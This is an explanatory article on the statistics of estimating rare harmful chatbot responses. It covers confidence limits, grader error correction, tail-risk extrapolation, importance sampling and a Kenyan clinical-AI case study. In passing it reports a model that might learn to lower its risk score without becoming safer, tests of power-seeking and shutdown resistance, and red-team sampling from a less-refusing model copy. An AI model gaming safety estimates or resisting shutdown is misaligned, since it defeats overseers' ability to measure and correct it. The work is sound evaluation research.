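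By the same rule, a developer needs 300,000 responses with no harmful ones to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 responses are harmful. If one response is harmful, the developer needs about 474,000 in total.

Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic to describe what their sample of 100,000 public conversations can detect. One failure in the sample corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, but a type of failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If a category shows no failures in 100,000 conversations, its rate could still be 3 per 100,000, which is 30,000 in a billion responses.

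Williams and colleagues arrived at almost the same threshold, 0.00286%, by a different calculation. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved after its release, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would be more common than this. For their roughly 700,000 responses, the rule of three would have given a much lower threshold, about 0.0004%. But a single odd response is easy to overlook, so they assumed that they would notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. At a rate of 0.00286%, a behaviour would occur about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They found nothing new. If their audit is as reliable as they assumed, this rules out any new misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 responses. A behaviour just under that limit could still occur about 28,000 times in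 a billion responses.

The rule of three applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, then failed on 11 in 100,000 responses in real use. These results don't conflict, because even a perfect score on 1,000 prompts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 300 per 100,000. But a rate above 300 in real use would not have contradicted the rule either, because the difficult prompts were not a random sample of real ones.

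### Repeated runs are not new cases

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so testers run each prompt several times. The large number of responses can make the interval misleadingly narrow.

Wu and colleagues gave each model their 100 medical cases 20 times, ten with each of two prompts. In the 2025 version, the worst model made a potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, with a 95% interval from 21.6% to 22.8%. The interval is narrow because they calculated it from the averages of independent trials, and the average changes little when a model answers the same 100 cases again. It shows what would probably happen if someone repeated the test with the same cases.

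A hospital's patients will differ from those in the 100 test cases. If those cases are treated as a sample of all the cases a doctor might bring to the model, n is 100 and the Wilson interval runs from about 15% to 31%. For 1,000 new consultations, the expected number with a potentially severe error is still 222, but the range is about 150 to 310, compared with 216 to 228 in the other calculation. By the same method, the best system's rate of 2.9% in the 2026 version has an interval of about 1% to 8%.

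The wider interval is slightly too wide because it is calculated as if the model either always gets a given case right or always gets it wrong. If the model fails on some cases only part of the time, averaging 20 runs removes some of the noise. An analyst with the results for each case could calculate the correct width. That calculation would still depend on the cases being a random sample, but physicians picked them for their detail and clinical importance.

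Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why more runs can't replace more cases. The variance (the square of the standard error) of an average score has two parts:

variance = (variance between cases + variance within a case ÷ K) ÷ n

Here n is the number of cases and K is the number of runs per case. Extra runs shrink only the variance within a case. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a test's questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance within a question is 1/6. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points with one run per question and 3 points with 20. More runs cannot bring it below 2.9 points. An analyst who treated the 2,000 answers from 20 runs as 2,000 independent questions would report a standard error of 1.1 points.

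Repeated runs are most misleading when a test finds no harm. The stress test that ran 90 prompts 100 times each produced 9,000 responses per model. If a model had passed all of them, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate for those 90 prompts. But the test has only 90 independent prompts, so the model could regularly fail on up to 3.3% of similar prompts. A forecast for new users' prompts should use this second limit, which is 100 times higher.

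### Prompts from the same source

Prompts can also be related without being identical. A tester may write ten dangerous requests and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of a request, the test has ten cases instead of 1,000, and finding no harm puts the upper limit on the harm rate at 26% instead of 0.3%.

Most real tests fall somewhere between those extremes. Statisticians deal with them by calculating a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of results from the same source:

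clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over those pairs

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores, s̄ is the average score, and each pair counts twice, once in each order. If prompts from the same source tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated the standard error both ways for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into many languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed.

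*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that ordinary confidence intervals can be far too narrow when test problems share templates. Qiu drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that generates many variants of each template. The model's score varied between sets with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

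The design effect, a formula from survey research, predicts most of this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems per source template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a small pilot. With ten variants per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of 7.7, about 2.8, restored the share of intervals containing the true score to nearly 95%.

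The correlation varies a lot between tests. For programming tasks grouped by software project, Qiu's pilot gave only 0.037, and putting 40 tasks into two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Reworded attacks on a chatbot seem more like the maths templates than the programming tasks, but someone would have to measure the correlation to be sure.

Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a reasonable number of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither ordinary nor clustered intervals were reliable on small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate. Qiu found that resampling whole templates, another common way to allow for clusters, produced intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time when there were ten templates. A test with very few clusters provides little information about how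 much clusters differ, so that information has to come from a pilot or earlier tests.

### Intervals for a risk difference and an NNH

To estimate additional harms, an analyst has to subtract the comparator's risk, which has its own uncertainty. The simplest interval for the difference is again the Wald interval, for which Bailey-Classen, Parikh and colleagues (2022), in *Concept of the Number Needed to Treat*, give the formula:

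d ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ is the risk with the system, p₂ is the risk under the comparator, and d = p₁ − p₂. This interval has the same faults as the Wald interval. If neither group has any harms, it runs from zero to zero.

Buonaiuto and colleagues used the Newcombe method instead in their review of breast cancer trials, because Wald intervals for an NNT or NNH are often too narrow. The method takes the Wilson limits for each risk, l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂, and combines them:

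lower limit = d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit = d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

If a test finds no harm in 1,000 responses from each of two chatbots, the Newcombe interval for the difference between their harm rates runs from 3.8 fewer harmful responses per 1,000 to 3.8 more. The test gives no reason to prefer either chatbot, but it doesn't show that they are equally safe.

In the earlier ulcer example, there were 30 ulcers among 1,000 people on the drug and 20 among 1,000 people not on it. The Newcombe interval for the difference runs from 4 fewer ulcers per 1,000 to 24 more, so we can't tell from these data whether the drug causes ulcers. With 10,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would be 5.7 to 14.4 more per 1,000. The NNH would then be 100, with an interval from 70 to 176, found by taking the reciprocal of each limit and swapping their order.

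That inversion works only if both limits are on the same side of zero. Otherwise the interval passes through infinity, as it did in the blood sugar trial. The NNH grows without limit as the difference shrinks towards zero. Past zero, the treatment prevents harm, and the number becomes an NNT, which falls as the difference grows.

Buonaiuto and colleagues explain a notation for this that the statistician Douglas Altman recommended. In their example, a treatment reduces a risk by 0.10, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.25. The reciprocals are 10, −20 and 4. Writing the interval as "−20 to 4" would be nonsense, because it leaves out the estimate of 10 and includes zero, which no NNT can be. Altman's version uses NNTB for the number needed to treat for one person to benefit and NNTH for one to be harmed:

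NNTB 10 (NNTH 20 to ∞ to NNTB 4)

The treatment might help one in every 4 patients or harm one in every 20, or it might do nothing.

Even specialists can make mistakes with this notation. For one breast cancer trial, NeoSphere, Buonaiuto and colleagues print a three-year NNT of 13 with an interval of "−6 to ∞ to 66", which excludes 13. The 6 and the 66 seem to be swapped, because an interval of −66 to ∞ to 6 corresponds to differences from −0.015 to 0.167, and the middle of that range is almost exactly 1/13. Hildebrandt and colleagues suspect that the awkward scale is one reason so few trial reports give an interval for their NNT.

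An interval for the risk difference contains the same information as Altman's notation and is easier to read. The Swedish mammography trial found about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, with an interval from 0.6 fewer to 0.3 more. In Altman's notation, the same result is NNTB 4,800 (NNTH 3,200 to ∞ to NNTB 1,600). Few readers would see from this notation that the trial found no clear difference.

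Newcombe's formula assumes that the two groups are separate. When testers give two models the same prompts, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each prompt and then the standard error of those differences. The same prompts are usually difficult for both models, so this removes much of the noise. In one of Miller's examples, the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, which halves the variance of the estimated difference.

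### When the grader makes mistakes

None of these intervals account for errors in the grader's labels. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag. Suppose a chatbot gives a million responses, 100 of them harmful, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
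| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags about 1,090 responses, eleven times the true number of harmful ones, and only 8% of its flags are right. It would score very well on a balanced test set, but here harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. The confidence interval wouldn't reveal this error, because with a million responses it would be narrow and centred on the wrong number.

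*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem at Pinterest, where a model labels a daily sample of posts. If 0.1% of views go to posts that break a rule, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. For rare violations, false alarms distort the total far more than missed cases do, so the Pinterest team writes its grading instructions mainly to reduce false alarms. The team reports that the posts wrongly flagged usually fall just short of breaking a rule. The same may be true of chatbots, in which case some of the 1,000 false alarms would be poor answers that don't meet the definition of harmful.

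Overcounting also happens when the events are fairly common. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of UK police incident logs. After a person reviewed a large sample and the researchers corrected for the model's errors, the estimate fell to 5.0%. That estimate is also uncertain because there was only one reviewer.

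If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are known, the correction is simple. The flagged share q contains the harmful responses it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for the true harm rate p gives a formula usually named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

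In the example, q is 0.00109, so p = (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0001, or 100 in a million.

In practice, someone has to estimate both error rates by comparing the grader with people. Suppose people identify 10,000 harmless responses and the grader wrongly flags 10 of them. The estimated specificity is 99.9%, but the exact interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. Putting those limits into the formula gives anything from zero to about 680 harmful responses in the million. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval that includes this uncertainty:

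variance of p = (q(1 − q)/n + p² × se(1 − se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀) ÷ (se + sp − 1)²

Here se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses that people labelled. A larger n shrinks only the term with q. In a simulation with a mediocre grader, intervals from the uncorrected labels almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

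Harmful responses that the grader misses matter most when it flags nothing. If the grader catches only half of harmful responses, a result of zero in 1,000 is consistent with a true harm rate of up to 6 per 1,000 instead of 3.

### Combining a model grader with human labels

Since people have to label some responses anyway, they could skip the grader and estimate the harm rate from their own labels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when using a corrected grader takes fewer human labels than using human labels alone for the same precision. They had eight models grade one another's answers on a multiple-choice test. Only 6 of the 56 pairings saved any human labels, and none did on a test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels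 as checking answers directly.

Those tests measured accuracy, where right and wrong answers are both common. Rare harms are even harder to measure. Under Choi and colleagues' formula, correcting the grader in the million-response example takes about 12 times as many human labels as having people label random responses directly, because they would have to measure the grader's 0.1% false alarm rate precisely enough to detect a harm rate of 0.01%.

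Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the grader's average over all responses and adds the average difference between the human and grader labels (human minus grader) in a smaller human-checked sample. A newer version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the grader gets. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which methods of this type are more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction. PPI++ is safer with a poor grader because it can give that grader little weight. In the million-response example, the weight would be about 0.08, and PPI++ would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 7%.

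The methods also make different assumptions about the human-labelled sample. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if harmful responses are more common in that sample than in the responses being measured. This is likely in safety work, where testers collect harmful examples on purpose. The sensitivity and specificity correction still works in that case if the grader's error rates are the same in both sets. But a grader probably raises more false alarms on borderline prompts than on requests about recipes or homework, so a specificity measured on borderline prompts may be wrong for real use. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by estimating error rates from a random subset of the sample used for the main measurement. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating the failure rate by maximum likelihood, with limits on how bad the grader can be, instead of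 correcting the result afterwards.

False alarms distort the difference between two systems' harm rates less than they distort either rate alone, provided that the grader has the same error rates on both. If one chatbot gives 100 harmful responses per million and another gives 200, the grader flags about 1,090 and 1,180. The difference is 90, close to the true 100, because most false alarms cancel. However, the relative risk appears to be 1.08 when it is really 2, so a report that gives only the ratio would badly understate the gap.

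The cancellation fails if the grader's error rates differ between the systems. A false alarm rate of 0.11% for one chatbot and 0.10% for the other adds 100 false alarms per million responses to the difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a serious case in biology questions. The measure was sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The same grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using one set of error rates for both models can produce a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Developers who compare a new model with its predecessor should therefore measure the grader's errors on both.

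For rare harms, it is probably most practical to use the grader to sort the responses and have people make the final decisions. Choi and colleagues describe the necessary statistics. They divide responses into groups, have people label a random sample from each, and weight each group's result by its size. In the million-response example, people could read all 1,090 flagged responses and find the 90 harmful ones, which removes the false alarms. They would still need to sample the unflagged responses to estimate how many harmful ones the grader had missed. If they read 1,000 of those and found no harm, the rule of three would give an upper bound of almost 3,000 missed cases, although the true number is 10.

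The same arithmetic applies to the 19,200 unreviewed conversations in the Ash audit, which has found three failures so far. If psychologists read a random 1,000 of those conversations and found no failures, the rest could still contain more than 50. To show with 95% confidence that the grader had missed no more than three, they would have to read about 10,000 conversations without finding a failure.

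## How can evaluators estimate failures too rare to appear in a test?

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge this limit for catastrophic failures, which their replayed conversations would most likely miss. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million harmless responses to show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million. A product that failed at that rate would still produce about 100 failures in a billion responses.

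Researchers have tried two ways to estimate failures too rare to appear in a test. One is to measure how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the closest ones. The other is to test risky prompts far more often than users send them, then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

### Extrapolating from near failures

A single harmless response doesn't show how likely a harmful one was. The same prompt can get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports tests of small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

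Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They measure it either by sampling many responses and counting how many show the behaviour, or by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word of a chosen sentence. The second method needs no sampling, but it gives only the chance of that exact sentence and misses every other wording of the same answer.

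They then convert each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 in a million scores −2.63, 1 in 100 scores −1.53 and one half scores 0.37. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the highest score among n prompts, Jones and colleagues set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which insurers and flood engineers use to estimate the risk of events worse than any on record. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three distributions. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel, is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues have only an informal argument for expecting a Gumbel here, so the main support for the method is how well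 it forecasts.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the tenth worst has a 1 in 100 million chance, and the eight between them fall on the fitted line log(share) = −3.32ψ − 14.28. Here, share is the fraction of prompts whose chance of producing a harmful answer is at least p, ψ = −log(−log p), and the logs are natural.

| Number of prompts | Highest score | Chance of harm from the worst prompt |
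|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | about 1 in 3 |

Jones and colleagues get three forecasts from such a line, including worst-query risk and behaviour frequency. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, shown in the last column of the table. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In this example, 1 prompt in 100,000 has at least a 10% chance of producing harm, and about 1 in 5.4 million has at least a 50% chance.

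The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when each gets a single response. It uses the at-least-one formula with a separate p for each prompt. In the example, it is 0.6% for 1,000 prompts, 44% for 100,000 and 99.7% for a million. The line also gives an expected count of about 5.7 harmful responses per million. An ordinary test of these 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found none. But about 99% of the 5.7 comes from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000, and the forecast for those prompts depends almost entirely on the line staying straight.

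### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 topics in chemistry and biology. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and checked them against the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also used the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

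Forecasts of the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and these were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. Larger tests reduced the average error, to about 20-fold with 1,000 test prompts.

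The methods differed more in accuracy when estimating behaviour frequency. The straight-line estimates were off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average, and the log-normal estimates by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. A small error in the height of the tail can cause a huge error in the estimate of how many prompts cross a threshold.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence or one keyword, not the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full responses per prompt and checked whether each contained a key term. The average error for the worst prompt was only about 1.5-fold, which is encouraging, but a response can contain the term without being useful to an attacker. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, but a model's choice between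 two options may not match what it would do.

All the models date from 2024, and the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts. Going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion responses is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend that far with only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. That seems optimistic, because any bend in the line could cause a much larger error over the longer range. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so the results don't cover new kinds of users or attackers who change their approach after each refusal.

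Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real users' prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though it extended from 250 prompts to only 2,050.

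They trace the errors to three causes. The first is chance, because the line is fitted to only ten scores. With the usual way of placing the scores on the graph, chance tends to make forecasts too high, which may be partly why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second is that the tail may curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is that the test may lack a rare type of prompt that real users send, which makes the forecast too low.

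A type of prompt missing from the test can make the expected count far too low, even when the forecast for the worst prompt looks reasonable. In the example above, suppose 1 prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that succeeds 20% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no such prompt. The line then stays the same and predicts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a 10% chance of producing harm, half the true figure. But about 20 of those 100,000 prompts use the trick, and they add 4 harmful responses on average. The line predicts 0.57 harmful responses in total, about an eighth of the true expected number.

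Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test to the deployment. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 1.8. Without safeguards, this training can make the model less safe. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, one training run made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers prevented this by blocking changes that would raise a prompt's risk. They have trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model might learn to lower its score without becoming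 safer.

### Oversampling risky conversations

Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to estimate rare failures in real traffic. The developer tests risky types of conversation more often than they occur in traffic, then weights each type's failure rate by its share of traffic. The same weighting is used to convert a test rate into a rate for real use.

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is risky, and the model fails in 1 of every 1,000 risky conversations. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 100 risky ones and most likely no failures. The developer could instead test 20,000 risky conversations and 980,000 ordinary ones.

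| Type | Share of traffic | Tested | Failures found | Estimated contribution per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.01% | 20,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 99.99% | 980,000 | 0 | 0 |

With the same number of tests, the developer now has 20 failures to count, when before it would probably have had none. The 95% confidence interval for the risky type's contribution runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 per 10 million. But software would have to screen about 200 million conversations to collect 20,000 risky ones.

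The result for ordinary conversations is much less precise. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 980,000 conversations is consistent with a rate of up to 31 per 10 million, about 30 times the estimate for the risky type. Over a billion conversations, the developer can expect about 100 failures of the known type but can't rule out about 3,000 others. Stratified sampling therefore measures a known danger well, but it can't show that the total is small without some other reason to believe that ordinary conversations are safe.

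It also can't oversample a type of request that is missing from old conversations, such as a request for something only the new model can do. Williams and colleagues recommend other kinds of testing for such risks.

### Oversampling harmful answers

Importance sampling extends the idea from a few broad types to individual prompts or answers. The researcher samples from a distribution q in which failures are common, then gives each result a weight that restores its true probability p:

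estimated failure rate = average of (p ÷ q for each failure, 0 for each success)

*Estimating Tail Risks* uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a single prompt. The method samples answers from an altered copy of the model that refuses less often. It then weights each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the copy's probability.

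Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the copy gives it 20% of the time. On average, 500 answers from the original would include 0.05 harmful ones, and 500 from the copy would include 100. Each harmful answer from the copy gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original's true rate.

This works only if the copy fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original also gives a second harmful answer 3 times in 10,000, but the copy gives it only once in 10,000. About 95% of the time, 500 answers from the copy won't include it, and the estimate will be around 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 4 in 10,000. When the second answer does appear, its weight of 3 raises the estimate to about 61 in 10,000. Statisticians call the method unbiased because its estimates average out to the true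 rate over many repetitions, but a developer who runs it once will usually get an estimate about a quarter of the true rate.

In the researchers' tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It could make Jones and colleagues' method more realistic by estimating the chance of any harmful answer instead of the chance of one fixed sentence. The researchers also used their estimates to predict the worst prompt in a larger set, and the predictions were close. However, the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, and both contained rewordings of the same requests. Their method also needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

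### Searching for rare prompts

Rare prompts are harder to search for than rare answers because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of this problem in which very small models read random text. They estimated how often a chosen word or part of a word would be the model's top prediction, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs, and they checked the estimates by running each model on about 4 billion.

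Importance sampling was the most accurate method, but its estimate is zero if the search finds no input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need such an input. The more elaborate one records the model's internal state on each input, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 inputs, that makes about 4 billion artificial states. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

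*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tries to improve on this with splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. An evaluator might run 100 prompts, keep the 10 that come closest to failure, and create new variants that come at least as close. The evaluator then keeps the closest 10% of those and repeats the process. If 30 of 100 variants fail after three rounds, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. Parulekar and Liu vary the model's internal states instead of its prompts, but the arithmetic is the same.

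On the same small models, the best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat recombination on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. Recombination could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might reasonably prefer recombination for that reason, but the same bias would be undesirable in an expected count meant for comparing two products.

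Splitting can also work without access to a model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied it to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only prompts and responses. They could estimate the probability of extremely long output with as few as 200 evaluations, and on the open models they also measured endless repetition. Both failures waste computing power. They are also easy to score by degree, which splitting requires, but it is less clear how to score how close a reply comes to dangerous medical advice.

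Eshra and colleagues got their prompts from a mathematical procedure that picks combinations of words, so the prompts don't resemble what people type. They say the probabilities are for comparing models under fixed conditions and don't estimate how often the failures occur in real use.

Oversampling and splitting both require making a model fail many times. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this could be dangerous if the failures are severe, as they might be for an agent with access to real systems. Extrapolation avoids that risk because it can use a test with no failures. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. A developer could then notice the worst prompts getting closer to producing a failure before one happens, and could include types of prompt missing from the original test.

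## How many harmful responses lead to actual harm?

Even an exact harm rate measures harmful responses rather than injuries. A harmful response can hurt someone only if a person reads it, believes it and acts on it, and a pharmacist or relative may intervene first. Faults in medical devices don't always cause injuries either, and the industry's risk-management standard, ISO 14971, divides the probability of harm into two probabilities.

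### The two probabilities

ISO 14971 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation* notes that the standard's examples of hazards include incorrect information, alongside electricity and heat. This often confuses manufacturers, because information can't injure anyone directly. The probability of harm is

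probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then causes an injury. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (Haimerl and Reich, 2025) applies this distinction to software that classifies patients as having a disease or not, where a wrong output is a hazardous situation but not yet a harm.

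For a chatbot, P1 is the harm rate in real use and P2 is the share of harmful responses that injure someone. P2 is itself a product of several steps. Suppose 80% of users read the dangerous part of a response, half of those believe it, and half of the believers act on it. Nobody catches the mistake in half of those cases, and 10% of the uncaught mistakes cause an injury:

P2 = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01

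With these invented figures, 1,000 harmful responses injure 10 people. If each of the five estimates were double the true value, the result would be 32 times too high. The post *probability of occurrence*, on a forum for regulatory specialists, warns that even P1 is hard to estimate in practice, and that people usually give a single number where they should give a distribution.

P2 also varies by type of error. Haimerl and Reich point out that a false alarm in cancer screening may cause worry and an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed cancer may be fatal. ISO 14971 therefore combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

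### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year qualification and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Since 2024, Penda's medical-record software has included AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns advice that the officer can ignore.

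*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) traced what happened to harmful advice from the first version of the tool. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which an officer had asked for the tool's most detailed kind of feedback.

| Step | Consultations | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,469 | |
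| Advice included a potentially harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Final notes reflected that recommendation, fully or partly | 67 | 58% |
| Follow-up found an adverse outcome from it | 0 | 0% |

By the rule of three, finding no injuries in 67 cases means that up to about 4% of adopted harmful advice could still injure someone, or up to 2 injuries per 1,000 consultations. Officers used the tool in 36,670 consultations during those three months. If all of them carried the same risk, there could have been anywhere from 0 to 75 injuries.

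Officers acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but on only 22% of the helpful ones that could have reduced a risk. This comparison may be unfair to the officers. When the researchers rechecked the cases with major safety concerns, they found that in most of them the tool had failed to object to something, such as an unsuitable treatment already in the officer's notes. Such a treatment would probably have stayed there if the officer hadn't consulted the tool.

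Before officers saw any advice, their notes raised a safety concern in 547 of the 1,469 consultations (37%). Reviewers considered harm certain in 42 of these and rated its likelihood as low or none in 294. The tool's advice fully or partly removed a risk in 118 consultations, while harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. The tool therefore removed more risks than it added, though this comparison treats all risks as equally severe. The study had no control group, and officers may have consulted the tool mainly about difficult patients.

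### 29,000 errors averted

In 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult that checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinical officers have to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared the two groups over 39,849 visits (the group sizes in its table add up to 39,579). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

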